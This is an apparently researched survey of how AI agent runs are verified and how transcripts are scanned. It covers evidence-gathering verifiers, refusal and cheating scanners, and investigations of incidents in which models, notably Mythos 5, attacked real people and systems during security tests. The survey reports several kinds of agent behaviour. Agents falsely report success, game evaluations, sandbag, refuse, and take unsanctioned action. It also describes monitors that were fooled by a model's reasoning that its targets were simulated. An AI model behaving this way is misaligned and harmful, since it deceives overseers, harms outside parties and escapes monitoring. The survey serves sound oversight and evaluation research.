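### An AI agent as designer

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which one researcher refined over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues also gave the job to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. They deleted the prompts, left the code, and gave the agent the researcher's design principles. The agent could keep only changes that did not increase false acceptances.

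In about a day, the agent reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the researcher. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is nearly 80% of 0.7. The agent had a considerable head start because it began with the principles developed during those three weeks.

When the verifier kept failing runs over trivial matters, the researcher wrote a general rule that separated nitpicks from critical failures. The agent, by contrast, tended to adjust a threshold or the wording for one failed case at a time.

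In a second experiment, the agent started from the researcher's finished prompts and improved on the researcher's best kappa. Its most effective change gave the outcome step the rubric score and required that step to name a specific critical problem before failing a run that had scored 95% or more. The gain may be partly luck, because the same prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 on different attempts. The agent also measured its progress on the same 140 runs it used to improve the verifier, so the result needs to be confirmed on new runs.

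### Judges from the second half of 2026

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, found that even very strong models accept too many failed runs as successes. It tested 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The strongest judges did adequately on the full set. On a subset of 284 hard runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. These scores are low partly by design, because the subset consists mostly of runs on which the annotators had disagreed.

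The judges accepted failed runs that the agent had declared complete far more often than they rejected sound ones, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. Advani suspected the same of the older judges that did so poorly on τ²-bench. Sun and colleagues also trained two open judges to resist false claims of success. Anyone can run these judges on their own machines. They cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the frontier models and came closest to them in accuracy.

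Results on phone tasks suggest that a judge may not need an elaborate design. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods, each with five models, on 931 human-labelled runs. The simplest method, which puts the task, the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots into one prompt, was right on 90.9% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash. No other combination of method and model did better. About half the runs were successes, so this accuracy corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.82.

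One of the weaker methods, which broadly resembles the Universal Verifier, has a model split the task into sub-goals and then checks the screenshots for each one. It was right only 78–84% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test the Universal Verifier, which has safeguards against badly chosen criteria that this method may lack, but their result shows that splitting a task into criteria does not alone make a judge accurate. Among the four better methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method only 11%.

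How a judge divides the run also affects its verdicts. In *iOSWorld*, a judge that scored each step separately wrongly credited the agents with meeting 188 rubric criteria, compared with 79 for a judge that read the whole run.

The best recent figures come from *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents in 16 applications. Three annotators rescored 960 runs without seeing the judge's scores. They rated 475 of the 480 runs the judge had accepted as complete successes and the other 5 as partial successes. They also rated 25 of the 480 runs it had rejected as complete successes. Adjusted for how often the judge accepts runs in practice, kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.94. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 1% of the runs that were not complete successes and rejected about 5% of those that were. Both error rates are far lower than the Universal Verifier's on its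 own test sets.

Two smaller tests fall in between. *StructAgent* (2026) used WebJudge's method with a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, and got 129 of 150 verdicts right. The judge accepted 7 failed runs and rejected 14 successful ones. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the strictest of four judges accepted 2 of 56 failed runs, while another accepted 10. The benchmark also has a separate judge for its simulated users, which agreed with the human labels on 77 of 100 runs. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14 because people had passed 90 of those runs.

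Much of the spread, from 0.94 down to near chance on hard runs, comes from which runs the researchers chose. Some of it comes from judges reaching different conclusions from the same evidence. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet classify 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, the two models disagreed on the verdict or its category in 74.

Models do somewhat better at identifying what went wrong when their labels are compared with people's. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model sorted errors in agents' attempts at reasoning problems into 17 categories. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.54, and its overall agreement with two annotators was comparable to their agreement with each other.

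All these judges depend on what the recording captured. If no screenshot shows whether a payment went through, a better prompt won't help the judge find out. A verifier such as *VeriCUA* (2026) can instead inspect the machine after the run.

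## What is gained when the verifier gathers its own evidence?

A user asked an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb mode on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed, the next screenshot showed only the desktop, and the agent reported success. The screenshots didn't show whether the click had worked. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how their verifier reopened the panel, found the switch still off, and ran several commands to make sure.

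Screenshots also leave doubt about stored data that isn't on screen. For example, a document can show an edit that the agent never saved. A verifier that is itself an agent can check by opening the file or querying the database. If it has only a recording, it can search for the relevant frame instead of relying on the frames supplied in its prompt.

### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

*VeriCUA*, which researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, applies one procedure to both live machines and recordings:

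1. It looks around before deciding what to check. On a phone, it lists the relevant apps, folders and databases. In a recording, it reviews the steps and frames.
2. It writes a rubric of hard requirements, which the run must meet, and soft ones, which are additional checks. Each hard requirement must follow from the user's request. If an app keeps its notes in a certain folder, that folder is a place to look, not a condition for success.
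3. It chooses a check for a requirement that is still open, such as a screenshot, a file read or a database query, and uses the result to choose the next check.
4. It links each finding to a check that it carried out. The program that runs the checks rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran. That program also labels the evidence, so the model can't promote a claim to an observation.
5. Fixed rules combine the findings and mark each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the case is unsettled, and on a live machine the verifier abstains.

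A screenshot taken before an action counts as asserted evidence, like the agent's closing message, because it only shows what the agent was about to do. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can never mark a requirement as met on that evidence alone. On a live machine, a single read of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, while marking it as unmet takes two separate checks that both contradict it. The current screen contents can only support other evidence, because they may disappear.

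On the refund desk, one hard requirement would be that the payments database contains a $102 refund for this order. After the agent replied "$102 has been refunded", the verifier would query the database, and one query would confirm the correct refund. If the query found nothing, the verifier would need a second check, such as the customer's account statement, before it could reject the run. The run that skipped the eligibility check would pass, because VeriCUA prompts the model to write requirements about the final state and ignore how the agent got there.

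The prompts also require quantities to match exactly. In one run on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three and reported success. Both verifiers compared with VeriCUA passed the run. VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run.

### Results on live machines

The online tests used AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific desktop software. The competing judge saw the instruction and the final screenshot and answered in one word. Both verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash.

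| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs the judge accepted | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed runs VeriCUA accepted | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Judge's accuracy, all runs | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| VeriCUA's accuracy, decided runs only | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Share of runs VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |

The AndroidWorld figures rest on very few runs. They imply that the judge accepted six failed runs and VeriCUA three, out of about 40.

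A judge that sees one screenshot is also a weak baseline. For the other baseline, a model wrote a script for each task, and the script had full access to the machine. These scripts accepted 16.9%, 25.9% and 21.7% of the failed runs, which is hardly better than the judge, partly because the model wrote each script without first inspecting the app, so some scripts looked for data in the wrong place.

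### What abstention does to the figures

VeriCUA's 95.1% and the judge's 78.4% are not directly comparable because they cover different runs. VeriCUA's figure excludes the runs on which it abstained, which are probably harder than average, so abstaining probably raised its figure.

The published rates make it possible to work out how many verdicts of each kind the two verifiers gave:

| | Judge: right / wrong | VeriCUA: right / wrong / no verdict |
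|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (74 runs) | 58 / 16 | 58 / 3 / 13 |
| OSWorld (361 runs) | 265 / 96 | about 250 / 32 / 79 |
| ScienceBoard (169 runs) | 121 / 48 | 109 / 10 / 50 |

VeriCUA gave far fewer wrong verdicts than the judge and abstained on the remaining runs, but it did not give more correct verdicts in any of the three environments. The reduction in errors is useful if someone can review the undecided runs, or if the user can discard them, as when choosing training examples. A support desk with 1,000 runs a day would need people to review about 200 of them.

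VeriCUA also reports an overall accuracy of 90.5% on AndroidWorld, which counts every abstention as a rejection. The verifier abstained on 13 runs, nine of which had failed, so the figure includes those nine abstentions as correct verdicts.

Most of VeriCUA's wrong verdicts were false acceptances: all 3 on AndroidWorld, 28 of about 32 on OSWorld and 7 of 10 on ScienceBoard. The evidence rules probably contribute, since they require one confirmation but two refutations. A shop that worries more about missing refunds than about false alarms could also require a second confirmation, but VeriCUA would then abstain more often. Because VeriCUA stores its findings, the shop could test the stricter rule on old runs without inspecting anything again.

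### When the reference label is wrong

All these figures treat the benchmarks' own evaluators as correct, and those evaluators make mistakes. VeriCUA's developers say that about 18 of its 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were successful runs that the official evaluator had marked as failures, which would leave about ten real errors. But the judge's 56 false acceptances may include many of the same runs, so correcting the evaluator's mistakes could lower the judge's count too.

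Cui and colleagues used human annotators to measure this effect. Their verifier, VAGEN, judged 361 OSWorld runs by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two annotators reviewed the runs that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures and agreed that 34 of them had succeeded. In one, the task was to rename a photo after the mountain it showed, and the script accepted "Mount Hua" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan". The same VAGEN verdicts matched the scripts' labels on 83.1% of runs and the corrected labels on 92.9%. The published precision and recall imply that correcting the labels lowered VAGEN's false acceptance rate from about 31% to about 12%.

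A verifier that inspects the machine can also help find bad labels. In 81 of 814 recorded runs, VeriCUA gave a firm verdict that contradicted the benchmark's label. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict, and agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the benchmark on 20. These results show only that one model agreed with another, but they would give a human reviewer a short list to start from.

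### How much comes from looking?

VAGEN gathers evidence in stages, starting with what takes the least effort to get. It first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, with the agent's plans removed. If that isn't enough, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the interface only after that. When Cui and colleagues took away the tools for inspecting the live machine, agreement with the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

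A separate paper from October 2026, also called *VeriCUA*, reports a somewhat larger gain. Researchers at Southwest Jiaotong University, Tsinghua and elsewhere split the verifier into a judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a probe, which carries out the checks. On OSWorld, the judge agreed with the benchmark on 74.1% of runs with no probing and 82.0% with up to two rounds. The researchers had trained this judge to ask for checks, so it may do worse without them than a judge designed to work without them. Still, both experiments suggest that live evidence adds roughly five to eight percentage points on OSWorld, though even with probing this judge disagreed with the benchmark on 18% of runs.

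The most important kind of access seems to depend on what the verifier is allowed to do. Google's VeriCUA can look at the interface but not operate it. When it also could not read files and databases, it reached a verdict on 45% of the AndroidWorld runs instead of 82%, though it accepted the same three failed runs either way. VAGEN can both click through menus and run commands. Its accuracy fell by nearly four points when it could not click, compared with about one point when it could not run commands.

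### Searching a recording

When the machine the agent used is no longer available, the verifier can only search the recording of the run. Google's VeriCUA makes up to three passes through the recording, looking first for supporting evidence and then for refuting evidence. If the passes are inconclusive, it uses the quick verdict it reached before the search. This happened in 23% of the WebArena runs, so the offline figures include many verdicts that the search did not support.

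VeriCUA was right on 70.4% of OSReward's hard runs, where the best judges had scored below 70%, and on 87.2% of the full set. (The two projects share a lead author.) The best of three competing judges, all using the same model, scored 65.7% and 83.7%. But OSReward's own judge, which makes a single call to that model, scored 87.0% on the full set, almost the same as VeriCUA. With Claude Opus 4.8, the single call reached 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard runs. For most recordings, then, a better model helps as much as a search and takes less effort, but the search helps on hard runs when the model is cheap.

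Gathering evidence can also show which verdicts deserve confidence. On the full OSReward set, the quick verdict rejected 625 runs, and 83.8% of those rejections were right. In 179 of them, the search also found firm evidence of failure, and 92.7% of those 179 rejections were right.

### Looking in the wrong place

Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *SkillTV-Bench*. They collected 681 runs by agents that had been given written instructions, called skills, for tasks such as financial analysis, robotics and software engineering. They used 478 runs for development and held out 203. The judge, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could open the files each run had produced, was right on 43.8% of the held-out runs. Only 47 of those 203 had succeeded, so a program that rejected every run would have been right 77% of the time.

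Balanced accuracy is the fairer measure here. It is the average of the accuracy on successful runs and the accuracy on failed runs, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The agent judge scored 56.8%. The same model scored 56.0% when it only read the run in one prompt, so being able to open files added almost nothing.

Han and colleagues then gave the judge its own skill for writing an inspection plan, carrying it out, logging the findings and only then reaching a verdict. A program repeatedly revised this skill using cases the judge had got wrong. Accuracy rose to 58.6% and balanced accuracy to 63.4%. False acceptances fell from 105 to 71 of the 156 failed runs, which is still nearly half. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because it is unclear how separate the held-out set was from the 36 runs used to choose between versions of the skill. Han and colleagues describe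 those runs as covering all 14 task families, and the held-out set also consists of 14 tasks.

The Tsinghua researchers found the same weakness in their probes. In one case, a probe had to check whether an agent had disabled a setting called Presenter Console. The untrained judge's instructions didn't include where to find the setting, and the probe stopped after nine steps without confirming the change. The trained judge's instructions included the menu, and the probe finished in two steps. Untrained judges averaged 68–70% agreement across three benchmarks, whether they ran on a small open model or on GPT-5.4. Training the small model raised its average to 74%.

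*SkillTV-Bench* leaves out the easy cases because it contains only tasks that agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The results from *AJ-Bench* (2026) are more encouraging. Across 516 runs in three domains, judges with tools consistently did better than judges without them.

### The price of access

VeriCUA could read everything on the test phones because the researchers gave it administrator access. A shop would have to give its verifier a login to the payments database, and that login should not allow refunds to be issued.

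The state may also change before the verifier checks it. If the shop reverses a refund an hour after the run, a verifier that checks later will find no refund and may conclude that the agent failed. VeriCUA therefore works from a saved copy of the phone's state and compares it with a record of the app's storage from before the run. This copy isn't exactly the state the agent left, because the researchers saved it after the benchmark's own evaluator had run. A shop can't save the state of another company's payment service, so it would need dated records from that service.

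A verifier can change the environment while inspecting it. VeriCUA reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. It only runs commands from a fixed list, and it compares a fingerprint of the stored data before and after the inspection. Cui and colleagues use a weaker safeguard when they restrict VAGEN to reading. They prompt the model not to change anything and have a second model check that it complies. They recommend running such verifiers in a sandbox with limited permissions. Clicking is the most useful of VAGEN's live tools but also the hardest to make safe. On a refund desk, for example, a verifier that clicks the wrong button could pay the customer again.

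Searching recordings also takes a lot of computation. VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per OSReward run, about ten times as many as the three competing judges combined. Live checks needed much less, at about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per AndroidWorld run, because one database query can replace many screenshots.

### Checking the verifier's own claims

A verifier that explores can misreport what it found, just like the agent it is checking. VeriCUA's citation rule proves that a check took place, but not that the model read the result correctly.

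*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for this. In its open-source verifier, Sauron, one model investigates the trace and the end state and submits each claim with the location of its source. A separate component fetches that source. It uses a program to compare exact values and gives anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the passage. If the investigator claims that a lookup returned $200 but the trace shows $250, the component rejects the claim. A verdict can rest only on claims that pass this check, and comes with a list of them. Because Sauron reads the trace as well as the end state, it could also catch the skipped eligibility check if the rubric requires one.

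Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant, in which people had labelled 2,586 rubric criteria as met or unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it marked as unmet really were. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in copies of sound runs. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the sound copies. It did better on both tests than the other verifiers the researchers ran. But the figures come from simulated accounts and the company's own test sets, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

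Checking the 100 runs with Sauron cost $298, or about $3 each, compared with 76 cents for a judge that read only the agent's reply. That judge's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was much lower, at 0.65 against Sauron's 0.96. But an older agent judge, which like Sauron could read both the trace and the end state, cost $235 and scored only 0.52.

If Sauron runs out of budget before settling a criterion, it marks the criterion as unmet rather than abstaining. A shop reading that verdict would have to open the list of evidence to find out whether the refund was missing or the verifier had run out of budget.

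## How are thousands of transcripts searched and incidents reconstructed?

At about $3 a run, checking 10,000 runs with Sauron would cost $30,000, most of it spent on runs where nothing unusual happened. Operators also often have questions about the whole collection, such as whether the agent ever reported a payment it hadn't made, or refunded an order to the wrong person in any run last month. They may want to know whether any agent on a benchmark exploited a broken test or acted on systems it had no permission to touch. A scanner is a cheaper way to look for answers. It is a rule or model prompt that someone runs over many transcripts to find one kind of event.

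Organisations that test AI models need scanners because a pass rate doesn't explain why agents fail. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, an October 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 attempts at 71 security exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they declared the task unsolvable with the information provided. These failures count the same in a pass rate as those of an agent that made a real attempt but lacked the skill.

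Agents can also fail because of a fault in the test. Transluce used Docent, its system for analysing transcripts, on InterCode, a benchmark where agents work in a live coding environment, and found that the agents were calling software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. The benchmark had correctly marked the affected runs as failures, but the original score understated GPT-4o's ability.

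### Seven steps and a refusal scanner

Researchers from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and four other institutions have written down a common method. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, divide the work as follows:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database with a consistent format, and filter out those that don't belong.
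3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into signals that a reader could point to in a transcript.
5. Write a scanner for those signals.
6. Compare its results with human labels.
7. Use the results, either to fix an immediate problem or as data for further research.

Their example of step 2 removes incomplete runs. That is reasonable when measuring ability, but a search for misconduct should keep them, because an agent could make an unauthorised payment just before its run crashes.

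The worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. A model scored unexpectedly low over ten attempts at each exercise. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had refused to take important steps because it considered them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway.

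Their first scanner searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but a manual check showed that keyword search wasn't enough. Models refused in many ways, the wording varied between generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A keyword can also appear without a refusal, as when an agent calls a command dangerous and then runs it.

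The second scanner was a model prompt with four possible labels:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it refuses persistently and never tries

The scanner read whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanning model sometimes continued the security exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its role in the prompt. They also recommend requiring scanners to cite the messages that support their answers, because scanners sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript.

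To validate the scanner, one of the researchers labelled 400 samples. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. It is unclear which model produced these scores, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanning model but gives the results for Sonnet 4.

The sample also seems to have contained many refusals. With 400 samples, an F1 score of 0.998 is only possible if the scanner made exactly one error and correctly identified between 200 and 332 positives. If "positive" means a refusal, at least half the samples were refusals. A scanner that does very well on such a set can still raise mostly false alarms where refusals are rare.

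After studying the results, the researchers widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task and call it unsolvable. They then reran the scanner on the same labelled set, so they had no fresh data to test the new definition on. The wider definition counts some cases of giving up as refusal, although AISI's 2025 study had treated the two as separate behaviours. It can also count agents that are right to call a task unsolvable, as with the OSWorld task that asked for the battery level of a machine without a battery. Refusal rates from two scanners are comparable only if both use the same definition.

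### Inspect Scout, METR's scanners and Docent

Dubois and colleagues built their example in Inspect Scout, an open-source library that AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs. The library's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, describes two ready-made types of scanner, one that asks a language model a question and one that searches for a text pattern. Developers can also write their own in Python. Scout reads transcripts from AISI's open-source testing platform Inspect, from commercial monitoring products, and from the coding agent Claude Code. If a user attaches human labels to a scan, Scout shows how well the results match them.

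The documentation gives no general accuracy figure, and such a figure would mean little, because accuracy depends on the question, the model and the transcripts. A scanner for missing commands can search for "command not found" and will rarely be wrong, but it is much harder to determine whether an agent suspects that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating a scanner whenever the model behind it changes.

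METR's *Running Scout Scans* describes a package of METR's own scanners for Scout, including ones for reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task), sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model could) and broken test environments. The guide doesn't report how accurate the scanners are, but it does explain how to choose which transcripts to scan. Its first example scans ten transcripts, in shuffled order, from evaluations that finished successfully, so someone looking for misconduct in crashed runs would have to change that filter. If a user supplies a list of transcripts and any of them is unavailable, METR's system doesn't start the scan, which prevents the user from mistaking a partial search for a complete one.

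CAISI had also turned to language-model reviewers to find cheating in its evaluations, because its staff could not read every transcript.

Docent is meant more for exploration. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, searches a collection for it, groups the matches and refines the description into a rubric. This is useful when nobody yet knows what to look for. But the more freely analysts can adjust the question, the more likely they are to find a pattern that others would miss after making different but equally sensible choices.

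### Following one very long run

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from AISI and Meridian Labs that is meant to limit that freedom. The tool is built on Scout. The analyst writes the task context and behaviour categories in a configuration file that others can inspect and apply to similar runs. "Structural" scanners extract facts already in the record, such as the number of tokens used or when a subagent started. "Judged" scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Transect puts the results of both on one timeline and links each label to the part of the transcript it came from.

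The demonstration is a single run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 used about 13 million tokens to write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched subagents 79 times, and they generated 89% of those tokens. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judged scanner labelled only two as forming hypotheses and none as designing an analysis. Pilditch and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these counts. The scanner gave each output a single label, so it may have missed a hypothesis that the agent formed while doing something else.

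The researchers also looked up the paper's 46 references in public registries, a check that depends less on a model's judgement. They could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. That doesn't prove the agent invented the 18, but it gives a reviewer a specific list to check.

Pilditch and colleagues had Opus 4.7 label each output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. This shows how stable Transect's labels are, but it doesn't show whether they are right, because a model that misunderstands "forming hypotheses" could make the same mistake five times. The study does not compare the labels with human ones, and the judge was the same model as the agent.

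Transect labels a subagent by the task the main agent gave it, which may not be what the subagent did. On the refund desk, a subagent labelled "eligibility check" might never have looked up the order.

The tool revealed little about how the agents had worked together. It found 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, but could not determine the purpose of the exchange in 558 of them. Some shell commands and direct messages had not been parsed, and the record lacked the contents of some files, so a better judge could not have made up for the missing information.

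### From examples to a frequency

A July 2026 post listed on AISI's blog reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. This doesn't show how often cheating occurs, since an evaluation counts whether it had one case or hundreds. The number of runs a scanner flags isn't a reliable measure of frequency either, because false alarms inflate it and missed cases reduce it. It can also rise from one month to the next just because someone improved the scanner's prompt.

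Reading the flagged transcripts removes the false alarms. To find out what the scanner missed, someone also has to read transcripts it did not flag, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. If those transcripts are a random sample, the result can be scaled up:

missed cases ≈ unflagged transcripts × (cases in the sample / sample size)

Suppose the shop scans 10,000 support transcripts for unauthorised refunds. The scanner flags 200, and reviewers confirm 150. They then read 500 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find 5 more. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests the scanner missed about 98 cases. The estimated total is then about 248, so roughly 2.5% of transcripts contained an unauthorised refund, compared with 1.5% if only the confirmed flags are counted. The scanner found about 60% of the estimated total.

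The estimate of 98 is rough because it is based on five cases. Another random sample of 500 transcripts could easily contain two or nine cases, which would give an estimate of 39 or 176. Reading more transcripts narrows this range.

The sample also has to be random. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing validation transcripts where the model was unsure and seeking out rare kinds of failure, which makes sense when improving a scanner. But such a selection contains more problems than the collection as a whole, so scaling it up directly would exaggerate the number of missed cases. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each group of transcripts by its share of the collection.

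Random sampling works poorly for very rare events. If the 9,800 unflagged transcripts contained only ten unauthorised refunds, a sample of 500 would have about a 59% chance of including none of them. Reviewers would need a different way to find a serious incident that happened once.

### The transcripts nobody searched

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet.

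To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts where the model also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts can estimate what a scanner missed only among the transcripts it was given, so a sample from the original 141,000, which did not include this set, could not have revealed the incident.

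Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests, training runs and logs from subagents. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, and Anthropic knew about them before it began. If the first stage had missed another incident among the other 472 million transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 47,000 chance of including it. For events this rare, a separate record of network traffic is more useful than reading more transcripts.

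According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test. The investigation then found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Investigators also need the logs to have survived, and after the intrusion at Hugging Face that same month, only some had.

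### What happened, and why

AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, covers 122 attempts at two security exercises. Investigators found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. The most serious involved Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned action in 9 of that model's 43 runs (21%). This rate can be calculated because the number of attempts is known, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use because the exercises deliberately allowed internet access and ran with the usual cyber safeguards turned off.

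The records were better evidence of what the agents had done than of why they had done it. In August, AISI said it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people. The model's written reasoning often referred to a simulation, but that reasoning, like a closing message, is asserted evidence.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on experiments in simulated copies of the original test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

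Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Making it clearer that the target was real did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

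Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% measures something different from the 21%, because the replays begin when the original run was already close to an attack. They show what the model tends to do from that point, but not how often it gets there.

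Anthropic acknowledged another limitation of replays when it recreated one of its own incidents. The recreation is a simulation, so a model that says it is in one is correct, and its behaviour there may not carry over to the real world. The experiments can make an explanation of the original run more or less likely, but they can't show what the model represented internally during that run.

In July, Anthropic said of its own incidents that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It revised this explanation in September after closer reading, replays with altered evidence and an examination of the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model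 had written. The evidence from the models' internal activity was weak, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in the training.

This matters for scanners as well as investigators. Anthropic tested whether its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught its three main incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most worrying, because they accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Judges of web agents make the same mistake when they accept an agent's claim that it applied a search filter.

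Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A scanner can follow that advice by checking actions first. It can use tool calls and network records to check whether the agent contacted a system outside its permitted list, provided that someone wrote the list down. Human investigators can judge whether the agent knew that the system was real.

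Those investigators can come from outside the company that built the model. Anthropic has published the full transcript of its Mythos 5 incident so that others can check its analysis. It has also given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

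## What do the open-source developer tools check, and what does openness add?

Few companies that deploy an agent have investigators to read its transcripts. For the rest, developers have released small tools, most of which install with a command or two. Some compare the agent's claim of success with the result. Others test a trace against assertions or a written policy, or check whether the logs are adequate. The makers' descriptions give little evidence that the tools are accurate, and none gives an error rate measured on ordinary runs.

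### Comparing a claim with the result

A software tool can return "success" without having done anything, and the agent will usually proceed as if it had worked. In *Your Agent Says "Done."*, the developer abhid describes TrueCall, a library that catches such failures. The user gives each tool a contract, a condition that must hold after every call. For example, after a call to create a file, a non-empty file must exist at the requested path. Ordinary code tests the condition, and if the condition doesn't hold, the agent gets a correction. If the test can't run, TrueCall returns "could not verify" instead of a pass.

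On the refund desk, a contract could require the payments database to show a refund matching the order number and amount in the agent's call. That would catch a refund that the service accepted and then dropped. It would miss the overpayment unless the contract also calculated the right amount, because the call and the database both show $120. It would also miss the missing refund, because the agent made no call to trigger the check.

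abhid tested TrueCall on retail tasks from τ²-bench, with an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tools that failed silently on purpose. By abhid's account, it caught every planted failure and raised no false alarms. That is what one would expect when the contracts test for exactly the failures that the developer planted. The more surprising result was that task scores barely improved. After a correction, the agent apologised to the customer and moved on 84% of the time, and retried the call only 8% of the time. When abhid reworded the correction as a blunt command, retries rose to 64%. abhid warns that the samples were small.

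TrueCall is a borderline case for this subject because it acts during the run, although the same contracts could also run afterwards.

AgentTrail only observes agents, comparing the files that changed on disk with the plan the agent declared and showing the user any gap, according to Enterprise DNA's *A 470-line local tool catches agents lying about their own progress*. It could reveal that an agent had reported a fix without touching the file. But it would not catch a bad edit to the right file, because the edit would match the plan, and it could not check a refund in a remote payment system, because the refund changes no local file. AgentTrail was four days old when the article appeared. Its creator had tried it on repositories of up to 78,000 files, which tests its capacity but not its accuracy.

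### When is a test result out of date?

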